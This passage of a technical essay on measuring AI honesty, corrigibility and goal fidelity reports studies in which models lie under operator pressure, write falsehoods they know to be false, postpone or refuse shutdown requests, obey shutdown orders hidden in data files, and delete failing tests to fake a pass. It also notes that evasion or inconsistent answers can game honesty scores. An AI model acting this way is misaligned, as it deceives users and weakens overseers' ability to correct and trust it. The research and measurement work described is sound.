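This also affects the study's main finding about scale. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples on which a model had no belief. It then disappeared on a stricter score, under which a model fails an example if it lies even once in ten attempts. The study provides good evidence that larger models were no more honest than smaller ones, but weaker evidence that they were less honest.

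The repeated attempts also suggest that some prompts reliably make GPT-4o lie and others hardly ever do. It lied on 44.5% of prompts in a single attempt and on 63.0% at least once in ten attempts. If every prompt had carried the same 44.5% risk, it would have lied at least once on more than 99% of them. Its score therefore appears to depend heavily on which prompts the designers included.

The automatic judge is another source of error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, its verdicts matched their labels in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether its earlier answer had been true, and its replies matched the judge's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

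*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that MASK checks only one proposition per example, so it misses models that lie about something else in the same answer. A language model that read whole transcripts often found lies in answers that MASK had labelled honest. The paper considers this less serious when researchers only compare models with each other, since the differences should still be apparent. That holds if MASK undercounts every model's lies by the same amount, but a model that tells the truth about the tested proposition and lies elsewhere in its answer would gain an unfair advantage.

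### Results for newer models

MASK scores have risen considerably since 2025, though not for every model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of about 45% for Meta's coding model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a transcription of results that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, lists that model at 95.4%, Opus 4.6 at 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 at 89.1%.

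The trend then reversed at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower MASK score than those of the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to prompts from operators, the businesses that build on a model. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to follow prompts to write that aliens built the pyramids or that the moon landing was faked. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the claims were false, but it complied partly because it considered them "low-harm".

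The same document describes a behavioural audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, in which Mythos 5.1 appeared somewhat more honest than earlier models. It was less likely to claim falsely that it had completed a task, and it flattered users less. The two results are compatible because the audit mostly measured unprompted behaviour, while MASK measures behaviour under pressure. But a company that reported only one result could truthfully describe the model as either more or less honest than its predecessors, depending on which it chose.

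### Writing the measure

ISO/IEC defines a quality measure element by a property and a method of quantifying it, so "number of lies" is not a complete element until someone has written down how to find them. MASK supplies a usable method. Suppose an evaluator applies it to the car assistant with these results:

- N = 1,000 prompts
- B = 800 prompts on which the assistant has a stable belief
- L = 240 lies among those 800
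- E = 400 evasions
- T = 160 truthful answers

At least four formulas could go by the name of honesty.

| Formula | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − L/B | 0.70 | How often the assistant avoids lying when it has a belief |
| T/B | 0.20 | How often it says what it believes |
| 1 − L/N | 0.76 | How often a prompt produces no detected lie |
| T/(T + L) | 0.40 | How often it is sincere when it takes a position |

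The measure 1 − L/B fits the definition of honesty better, because evading a question isn't lying. Ren and colleagues use 1 − L/N for their headline score, which can fall when a system learns more, even if the system is no more inclined to lie. Suppose an updated assistant has stable beliefs on 950 prompts and still lies on 30% of them. It now tells 285 lies, and 1 − L/N falls from 0.76 to about 0.72.

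The weakness of 1 − L/B is that an assistant that refuses every question scores a perfect 1. In a reply to readers of the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers accept that a model that always evades should count as telling no lies of commission. Evans and colleagues likewise note that a system that says nothing is trivially honest. A developer who trained a model on 1 − L/B could therefore raise its score by making it evasive. Training on T/B would create the opposite problem, because an assistant would lose marks for keeping a customer's address confidential.

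A sensible specification would require 1 − L/B and report the share of evasions, E/B, alongside it. Here the two values are 0.70 and 0.50. A buyer could then see whether a rise in honesty came from more truthful answers or more evasions.

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. With 800 cases, it gives a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.73. If the judge is wrong on 13.6% of them, as in the hand-labelled sample, and every error runs in the same direction, the true value could be as low as 0.56 or as high as 0.84. Errors will usually cancel out to some extent, but hand-checking more verdicts would improve this measure more than adding prompts.

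### Four hard cases

A dealer might use the car assistant to train new staff by having it role-play a dishonest seller who insists that a wrecked car has never had an accident. That statement would be a lie if the assistant made it to a customer, but it isn't one here because the trainees know the seller is fictional. The evaluator therefore needs to know who will read the statement and whether they are likely to believe it, which the text alone may not reveal. Ren and colleagues leave out obvious fiction and build the intent to mislead into their scenarios instead of checking for it. Some of the conspiracy theories that Mythos 5.1 wrote may be closer to fiction than to deception. Even so, an operator might not want a model to decide which falsehoods are harmless.

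Skill at deceiving within a game is another separate property, since a model could well be excellent at playing an impostor and never lie to a customer. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of hidden identities, and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.58 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

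**Misleading omission.** A customer asks whether the car has had engine trouble, and the assistant truthfully answers that it got a new engine last year but leaves out that the new engine has already failed twice. MASK counts such answers as evasions, so they raise 1 − L/B as much as an open refusal does. If 100 of the 400 evasions were misleading in this way, counting them as failures would lower the score from 0.70 to 1 − 340/800, or about 0.58.

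It would be better to count them separately, because they require a different judgement, about what the customer would conclude from the answer. Anthropic's audit scores important omissions separately. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system whether a trusted third party would find its earlier statement misleading, although this only helps if the system answers that question honestly.

The consistency check removes an example if the assistant's stated belief changes with the wording, as when it calls a car safe but also agrees that its brakes are dangerous. This avoids counting confusion as dishonesty, but it also lets an evasive system keep its lies from being counted. Suppose the assistant starts giving conflicting neutral answers on 200 of the 240 prompts where it used to lie. Then L falls to 40 and B to 600, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.93, although customers hear the same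 falsehoods as before. The evaluator should therefore report B as well, and investigate if a capable system has few stable beliefs on a topic where it has an incentive to lie.

The manufacturer could give the assistant a convenient false belief by training it on documents claiming that a certain model's brakes have no defect. The assistant would then make the same claim both under pressure and in neutral conditions, so its honesty score would be perfect. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". It could also arise by accident if training rewards both honesty and a false statement, because believing the statement is the easiest way to get both rewards.

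No honesty measure can detect this, because the assistant is honest. If anyone has lied, it is the manufacturer. Comparing the assistant's accuracy on different kinds of facts might reveal the problem. If it is right about 95% of ordinary facts but only 60% of facts that hurt sales, the gap should be investigated. This test requires evaluators who know the truth about the brakes.

### Does the model believe anything?

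All of these formulas assume that a neutral question reveals what the model believes. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a system without beliefs can't lie under their definition. A sceptic could say that MASK just compares two outputs. When asked for a press release, the model produces text typical of press releases, and when told to be a helpful assistant, it produces text typical of encyclopaedias. On this view, neither output is what the model "really" thinks, and the honesty score measures consistency, one of the neighbouring characteristics that honesty was supposed to differ from.

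Ren and colleagues reply that a stable answer is enough. They define a belief as what the model answers when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked and give directions to Paris when someone wants to drive to the capital. They found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if the answers came from stored knowledge. Many philosophers understand human belief in a similar way, as a set of dispositions to speak and act.

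This reply works for ordinary facts, because the neutral answer predicts what the model will do in other situations and the pressured answer usually doesn't. A model that writes that the moon landing was faked will still get the date of the landing right in a history quiz. However, MASK's checks test this only weakly. Repeating a question three times shows little about how the model uses the answer elsewhere, and only the yes-or-no propositions come with related questions. A stronger test would examine actions, such as whether the car assistant books a brake repair for a car it has just described as safe.

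The reply fails when the model also has a reason to lie in neutral conditions. A system concealing an objective would deny it with or without a pressure prompt, so its answers would agree and the evaluator would record the denial as a sincere belief. MASK avoids this problem by using questions about public facts, which few systems have any reason to hide. For the same reason, a high MASK score is poor evidence that a system is honest about itself.

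Evans and colleagues define lies without referring to beliefs. They call a falsehood a lie if the system has strongly selected it for its own benefit, with little regard for the truth. An evaluator could test this by varying the facts and the incentives separately. If the assistant's description of the brakes changes with its commission but not with the state of the brakes, it is lying by this definition. But the evaluator has to know what benefits the system, which is easy when it earns a commission and hard when its objective is unknown.

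### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on these activations to separate true statements from false ones. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that such classifiers often failed on simple variations, such as negations of the statements. A classifier that labels "Paris is in France" as true but mislabels "Paris is not in France" has probably learned to detect something other than truth.

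Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them, because it tests cause and effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing the activations of Llama 3.3 70B in a direction associated with honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest for facts already stored in the model or given in the prompt, which suggests that the truth is still available to the model when it lies.

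*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) supports this conclusion with a different method, which deletes a small, selected share of a model's weights. When ordered to lie, the unedited Llama 3.1 8B made clear false claims 68.4% of the time. Asking it to be honest lowered this to 55.7%, and deleting the selected weights lowered it to 8.3%. Its correct answers rose from 32% to 92%, so the model already had most of the knowledge. Deleting random weights of similar size made almost no difference.

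The same experiments cast doubt on whether the deleted weights are specific to lying. The researchers also selected weights using falsehoods presented as fiction or as mistakes. Averaged over five small models, deleting the weights selected using fiction reduced lying by 22 percentage points, and deleting those selected using mistakes reduced it by 18, compared with 14 for weights selected using orders to lie. Deleting weights selected using truthful paraphrases had no effect. The method therefore seems to find what a model uses to produce falsehoods of any kind, including fiction and mistakes, which are not dishonest.

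A detector of dishonesty would have to distinguish these cases, and testing it requires examples that researchers already know to be lies. They can't take the labels from a language model that reads the transcripts because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, that model would score 100% by definition and no internal detector could do better. They can order a model to lie, which gives reliable labels, but an ordered lie may look quite different inside the model from one it tells to protect its own objective.

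## Corrigibility as a sub-characteristic

Corrigibility looks easier to measure than honesty because an engineer can see whether a system obeyed an order to stop without knowing what the system believes. But operators rarely give such orders, and a capable system may influence whether they do. A system that stops for anyone who asks is also unsafe.

### What the definition requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues give the standard definition in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum conditions. The table illustrates these conditions with an AI agent that buys supplies for a company.

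| Condition | What the purchasing agent would do |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | Stop buying when an operator orders it to |
| Not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | Describe the cost of a stop truthfully, even if this makes a stop more likely |
| Tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report them | Tell the operators that their stop button no longer works |
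| Preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes or creates other agents | Start only assistant agents that also obey the stop button |

Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to violate these conditions, because the agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't easily remove that reason. Suppose the purchasing agent earns 100 points for finishing its work, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will press the stop button. The agent can give up 5 points to mislead them into never pressing the button.

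- If a shutdown earns 0 points, an agent that doesn't interfere expects 80 points, and one that misleads its operators gets 95.
- If a shutdown earns 200 points, an agent that doesn't interfere expects 120, but one that behaves so badly that the operators are sure to press the button gets 200.
- If a shutdown earns 100 points, the agent gains nothing by interfering either way.

With the payoffs balanced, the agent has no reason to tamper with the button or to maintain it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) notes that such an agent need not preserve equipment used only during a shutdown, or avoid creating assistants that ignore the button. Accepting shutdown, maintaining safety measures and building obedient assistants are therefore separate properties, and each needs its own metric.

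*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses a narrower requirement, that the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. This leaves out repairs, modifications and successors. Competence matters for measurement because an agent that never did anything would otherwise get a perfect score. Thornley proves that, under assumptions that look innocuous, agents that care whether the button gets pressed will try to influence it, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. Many useful tasks require patience, so there is a trade-off between making an agent useful and making it easy to shut down.

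Under the demand in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an agent should shut down on request, and not try to prevent such requests, in circumstances that the person stating the demand has to specify. An immediate stop is fine for a system that sorts photographs, but could be dangerous for one that runs an electricity network. Thorstad also lets the agent encourage its own shutdown, which might be desirable if its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe.

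Thorstad is interested in catastrophic cases and argues that existing evidence tells us little about them. In several experiments, AI models have resisted or sabotaged a shutdown, in some cases just to finish a harmless task. Clearer instructions often reduced this behaviour, which falls far short of ignoring an urgent warning of disaster. But an engineer can find C useful without settling that dispute, because a corrigibility requirement that doesn't specify the circumstances is as incomplete as an alignment requirement that doesn't specify the target.

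### What a system would do if asked

All four conditions are counterfactual: they concern what a system would do in situations that may never arise. If the stop button has never broken, nobody knows whether the purchasing agent would report the fault. If telling the truth has always served the agent's goals, its record of honesty doesn't show whether it would lie to avoid a shutdown. If it has never created an assistant, nobody knows whether it would create an obedient one.

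Carey and Everitt express the point formally for shutdown. Let H = 0 mean that a person requests shutdown, and S = 0 that the system and any agents it has created have shut down. Their definition of obedience is

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" means that somebody steps in and makes the request, whether or not the situation would have led to one. They contrast this with obedience "on distribution":

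P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

This weaker condition requires only that the agent obey any request it receives in the normal course of events. An agent that nobody orders to stop meets it, even if the agent has disabled its stop button and flatters its operators so well that they never try to use it. An operating log can reveal violations of the weaker condition, but full obedience also depends on how the agent would respond to requests that nobody made.

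A log of successful shutdowns doesn't prove that a system obeys shutdown commands. Carey and Everitt discuss a chatbot that ignores what its user says but infers what the user wants, and closes the conversation whenever that would be best. As long as the user asks to stop at exactly those moments, its log looks the same as that of an obedient chatbot. The difference appears only when the user changes their mind and the chatbot's guess is out of date. Thorstad makes a related distinction using a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog's preference can change once it is given an order, so observing it without orders isn't enough to establish what it will prefer after one. A later section discusses the wider problem of whether any set of tests can establish such dispositions.

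### The acceptance ratio

The obvious measure follows the ISO/IEC pattern:

X = A/B

Here A is the number of correction requests the system accepts, and B is the number it receives. Suppose a company sends its purchasing agent 1,000 requests to stop or change course. The agent accepts all 950 of the low-stakes requests, such as one to pause before ordering printer paper, and 30 of the 50 high-stakes requests, such as one to cancel a large contract it has almost concluded.

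X = (950 + 30)/1,000 = 0.98

The rate for high-stakes requests is 30/50, or 0.60. A buyer who sees only the 0.98 will think the agent accepts nearly every request, although it refuses two in five of the high-stakes ones. The company can also raise X to 0.998 without changing the agent, by adding 9,000 requests about printer paper that the agent accepts. The ISO/IEC measure of resistance to hackers has the same weakness, since a tester can add any number of crude attacks.

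Reporting the two rates separately fixes this, but the high-stakes rate is then based on only 50 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.72, so the company would have to create many more high-stakes cases to get a precise figure.

It would also have to define "high stakes". Cancelling the contract might matter a great deal to the company and not at all to the agent, or the other way round. The best test of corrigibility is a request that conflicts strongly with what the agent is pursuing. If the agent pursues something its developers don't know about, they can't tell which requests those are.

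### Shutdown requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to test far more situations than operators would normally produce. The method cuts off a recording of an AI agent at work, inserts a shutdown request and lets a model continue. The recordings come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in 50 recordings from each source, for a total of 63,000 tests.

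The requests range from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent has nearly used up its budget. A model can stop, postpone or refuse, and it can first check a digital signature that confirms the request comes from a trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance. Models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for the SWE-chat recordings and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified.

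Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the request was plain text with no signature. In another test, they hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent had to read for its task. The right response was to keep working, because operators don't send orders inside data files. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Non-compliance, with signature | Stopped, with signature | Non-compliance, no signature | Stopped for hidden requests |
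|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first two columns don't add up to 100% because some replies, such as empty or malformed ones, neither stopped nor continued the work. Fable 5 never defied a signed request, yet it stopped only 93.9% of the time. Someone studying resistance will want the non-compliance rate, but an operator in an emergency will want the stop rate, because every failure to stop matters, whatever its cause. Specification writers therefore have to state which rate they mean.

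As in the purchasing example, averages don't show the worst cases. Qwen's 11.7% rate on Terminal-Bench 2 combines 2.3% for requests saying the task has been cancelled with 27.5% for requests citing an emergency in the company's live systems.

Some of the recorded non-compliance is probably not resistance. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18% of the plain "stop now" requests. But in nearly half of all the non-compliant replies to that request with classifiable reasons, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the "postpone" command. Other cases are harder to excuse. About 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but had not yet submitted it.

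The method has limits, most of which Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. A reply that chooses "stop" doesn't show that a running process would stay off. All the goals came from the instructions in the recordings, so the results are weak evidence about goals that a model might have acquired in training. And because the test always includes the request, an agent that would have talked its operator out of making it still gets full marks.

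### When more compliance is worse

The hidden requests show why a higher acceptance rate isn't always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the requests in the ordinary tests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones, so anyone who could slip a sentence into a file could probably halt it. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored every hidden request, but it also defied almost half of the ordinary ones when it had no signature to check. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model with low rates of both errors. Each model received only 32 hidden requests, all worded the same, so small differences between models mean little. Biyani and colleagues tested hidden requests only without signatures, so their results don't show how well a signature check would prevent false stops.

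In *The Pushback Paradox* (October 2026), Bühler, Exler and colleagues tried to place models on a single scale of compliance. They adapted the marshmallow test, a classic study of children's patience, into a game of up to 15 rounds. In each round the model either takes its marshmallow, which ends the game, or waits.

- In the active probe, taking pays one marshmallow and waiting until the end pays two. The user orders the model to take.
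- In the passive probe, taking pays one marshmallow for every remaining round, so up to 15, and waiting until the end pays three. The user orders the model to wait.

Obeying costs marshmallows in both probes. Bühler and colleagues interpret obedience in the active probe as a sign that users can exploit the model, and obedience in the passive probe as a sign that they can stop it. Each model played each version 20 times. If c_A and c_P are the shares of active and passive games in which it obeyed, the compliance index is

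κ = (c_A + c_P)/2

Seven of the twelve models mostly obeyed in both probes, which puts them near κ = 1. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly disobeyed in both. The index for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.025, and its responses often described the order as a test or an attempt at manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 always waited, so they had c_A = 0, c_P = 1 and κ = 0.5.

A model that always let itself be exploited and could never be stopped would have c_A = 1 and c_P = 0, and its index would also be 0.5. The combinations that Bühler and colleagues consider best and worst can therefore have the same index. They recognise this and plot the two rates separately. None of the twelve models clearly had the worst combination. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest, with κ = 0.675. However, in 13 of its 20 passive games it waited for 14 rounds and then took the marshmallow in the last one, apparently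 treating the game as over. Counting those games as obedience raises its index to 1.

With 20 games per probe, a model with a perfect record could still have a true rate of about 83%. A deeper problem is that the same user gives both orders, with the same authority. If the user has the right to dispose of the marshmallows, a model that refuses to take one is overruling the user, and the seven obedient models are more corrigible than Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the user has no right to give the order, refusing is correct. The game doesn't specify which is true, so neither κ nor the two separate rates can show which models are corrigible.

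### A relation or a quantity?

These results support a general objection to putting a number on corrigibility:

1. Accepting a correction is corrigible only if the person who orders it is entitled to do so, and the circumstances are ones in which the system should comply.
2. A score attached to the system alone leaves out the person, the entitlement and the circumstances.
3. The same system can therefore be corrigible towards its operator and not towards the operator's deputy, and two systems with equal scores can differ in corrigibility.

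Corrigibility is therefore a relation between a system, some people and a setting, not a quantity that the system has more or less of. Carey and Everitt similarly call their version of corrigibility a joint property of the agent and the human. It requires the agent to obey and the person to ask for a shutdown whenever one is needed, so the same agent could produce different results with an attentive operator than with a distracted one.

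The premises seem right, but the conclusion doesn't rule out measurement. A car's fuel consumption depends on the driver, the load and the road, and engineers measure it by fixing all three in a standard test. An evaluator can do the same by specifying who may give orders and in which circumstances, and then scoring the two kinds of request separately, as in the earlier example of operators and impostors:

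X = authorised requests obeyed / authorised requests made

Y = unauthorised requests declined / unauthorised requests made

Within these limits, corrigibility does admit of degree.

However, two rates don't always determine which agent is better. Suppose one agent has X = 0.99 and Y = 0.20, and another has X = 0.90 and Y = 0.95. A company that receives 100 genuine requests and 10 fake ones can expect 9 errors from the first agent and 10.5 from the second. If it receives 100 of each, it can expect 81 errors from the first and 15 from the second. The better choice depends on how often strangers try to interfere, and on how much worse it is to ignore a genuine stop request than to obey a fake one. Both vary between companies, so a supplier can publish X and Y but can't combine them into a single corrigibility score that is valid for every customer.

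Measuring the two rates also requires knowing which requests are authorised. A signature proves that the sender has the right key, but the key may be stolen. If a manager orders the agent to continue and a safety officer with an equally valid key orders it to stop, the specification has to state whose order prevails. An authorised person can also give a harmful order. Carey and Everitt accept that designers will have to limit users' control in some cases, so X = 1 isn't always the right target.

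### Proposals for a formal metric

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training AI models with one overriding goal, to empower a designated person or group, the principal, to guide, correct and control them. Corrigibility is therefore always defined relative to a specified principal. Their research plan, which had not yet produced results, includes a mathematical measure of corrigibility that could serve as a training reward, and tests of whether a model shuts down in varied contexts, accepts new goals, reports its uncertainty and copes with unclear authority.

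In *0. CAST*, an earlier overview, Harms argues that the intuitive idea of corrigibility is clear enough to support a formal measure, but doesn't regard the existing version as adequate. One possible measure is how much the principal's choices influence what the agent does later. Suppose the principal picks one of four purchasing policies, all equally likely. If the agent adopts whichever policy the principal picks, its later behaviour carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the choice. If it always follows its own policy, the figure is 0. If it treats two of the four policies as the same, the figure is 1.5. This gives a scale with a meaningful zero. But if the formula takes the maximum over everything a principal might do, an agent that obeys only orders containing an obscure phrase also scores 2 bits, even though its operators may never find the phrase.

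Carissa Cullen, Elliott Thornley and colleagues have developed a measure that they can already compute, as Thorstad explains. They train agents to be indifferent to how long they keep running. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the agent brings about each possible running time, then

Neutrality = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

An agent that can run for either 2 or 5 steps scores the maximum of 1 bit if it makes both equally likely, and 0.47 bits if it chooses the longer run 90% of the time. Thorstad objects that neutrality lowers the agent's average reward. If the short run yields one coin and the long run two, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins, whereas an ordinary agent would always choose the long run and get 2. The formula is also incomplete as a measure of corrigibility because it leaves out requests, so an agent that ignored every order and tossed a coin to decide when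 to stop would count as perfectly neutral.

All such metrics become riskier when developers train on them. Soares and colleagues considered penalising agents for deception and for blocking the stop button, but rejected the idea because an agent that still had a reason to resist would look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalties didn't cover. They wanted agents with no reason to resist, which is hard to confirm with a behavioural score.

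Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues mathematically for keeping the parts separate. Soares and colleagues had also stated five formal requirements, which are much the same as Thornley's plus the demand that successors obey shutdown commands. Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises a single reward stream can't meet all five across a broad class of situations. He instead proposes scoring deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, caution and task performance separately, and weighting them so heavily in that order that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. The resulting agent meets the requirements in a simplified game, largely because it always waits for human approval before acting.

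Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so a corrigible agent can do harm on average and an agent that does good on average can ignore orders. Harms acknowledges in *0. CAST* that corrigible AI would be "extremely vulnerable to misuse". Potham and Harms give an example in which an AI refuses a principal's order for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they label the refusal as not corrigible. Most buyers would want the refusal, so they would have to specify a maximum as well as a minimum level of corrigibility.

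### What nobody has measured yet

The published results on signed requests cover only whether a model says it will stop once a request arrives, which is one part of one condition. Some of the remaining parts seem measurable with existing methods. An evaluator could break the stop button in 100 tasks and count how often the agent reports or repairs it. To test successors, the evaluator could let the agent start assistants, then order everything to stop and count the assistants still running. To test modification, operators would need to change the agent's instructions or retrain it, since an agent might accept a pause and still resist a new goal.

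It is harder to measure whether an agent prevents stop requests, because testers would have to detect requests that were never made. They could run the same task with and without messages from the agent and compare how often operators decide to stop the agent. As with the abandoned stops discussed earlier, they would still have to tell honest warnings from manipulation.

Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can also avoid shutdown without deception, by making itself so indispensable that stopping it would do serious damage. A sensible operator will then leave it running. They therefore also require that people can always stop the agent without ending up worse off than some neutral level. Checking this means estimating what would happen after a shutdown and how bad it would be for the people affected. A company could partly check this for the purchasing agent by switching it off for a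 week and seeing whether staff can still order supplies.

Even a complete set of tests could cover only a limited period. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate corrigibility. The question becomes tractable over a fixed, finite number of steps, at least in the mathematical model. A certificate for a real system would have to specify the version, circumstances and period it covers, and who is entitled to give the system orders.

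## Goal fidelity as a sub-characteristic

A system that accepts every correction can still pursue the wrong goal until someone notices. Goal fidelity is how closely the goal a system pursues matches the one people gave it. It is hard to measure because right and wrong goals often lead to the same behaviour, and because people rarely write down everything they want.

### Success, obedience and purpose

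For example, users of the programming agent from earlier sections want it to repair a program, but its training rewarded it for passing the tests.

| Property | What it requires | Present without goal fidelity | Missing despite goal fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | The program works afterwards | The agent repairs the program only because that is the easiest way to pass the tests | It looks for the fault and can't find it |
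| Instruction following | The agent does what the words say | Told to "get the tests to pass", it deletes the failing ones | Told to change line 40, it changes line 41, because the number was plainly a slip |
| Goal-directedness | The agent adapts its actions to reach some goal | When someone locks the test files, it finds another way to fake a pass | Not possible, since a system without a goal can't be faithful to one |

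A buyer wants both goal fidelity and task success, but the two need separate scores. Although more skill helps an agent that can't find the fault, it makes an agent that fakes test passes harder to catch.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the classic experiments, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

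They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to a new setting but it pursues the wrong goal there. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But running right led to just as much reward in training and was apparently easier to learn.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal instead of the goal itself. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

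Low reward alone doesn't show goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that falls into lava through incompetence also scores badly. The formal definition also requires the agent's path to be more probable, on average, if something optimising a reward produced it than if a fixed routine with no goal did. Calculating this requires prior assumptions about which goals and routines are likely. Langosco and colleagues did the full calculation only in a small grid world.

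A system may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent has one component that chooses moves and another that estimates how promising a position is, and each learned a different substitute for the coin.

In this case, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. But to make such changes, designers have to know which wrong goal to guard against.

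### Scoring the cases that matter

Suppose an evaluator tests a CoinRun agent on 1,000 levels. In 990 of them the coin lies at the end, and the agent passes them all. In the other 10 the coin lies elsewhere, and the agent gets it in two of them.

All levels: (990 + 2)/1,000 = 0.992

Levels that separate the two goals: 2/10 = 0.2

The usual formula gives 0.992, which is a fair measure of task success on this mix of levels but almost useless for measuring goal fidelity, because an agent that ignored coins would score at least 0.99. The denominator should include only cases in which the given goal and a rival goal lead to different results.

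The 0.2 is also imprecise, since with only ten cases its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.51. If the agent died on the way in one of its eight failures, that failure isn't evidence about its goal and should be excluded, which would make the score 2/9.

An agent can also pick up a coin by accident because it happens to lie on the route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like moderate fidelity. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Correcting for this gives

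(0.5913 − 0.5550)/(1 − 0.5550) = 0.08

Even the remaining 0.08 may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent kept running to the right and didn't seek out the coin.

Each rival goal needs its own test cases. Moving the coin distinguishes "get the coin" from "run right", but not "run right" from "run to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "run right" was the better description. A specification should therefore list the rival goals tested, for example "0.2 against running right".

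### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but on the training levels of CoinRun it can't distinguish a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the end of the level, because the coin is always at the end.

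Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Behaviour then depends on both a goal and a way of planning, and an observer can trade one off against the other. An agent that runs past a coin may be

- competently pursuing the end of the level
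- pursuing the coin with a planner that looks for coins only at the end
- pursuing the left-hand side with a planner that always picks the worst move

All three explanations fit the same path. Preferring the simplest one doesn't solve the problem either. An observer can always claim that the agent plans perfectly and that its goal is to do exactly what it did. This explanation is hardly more complicated than a description of the behaviour. The true explanation can't be much simpler, because it has to produce the same behaviour.

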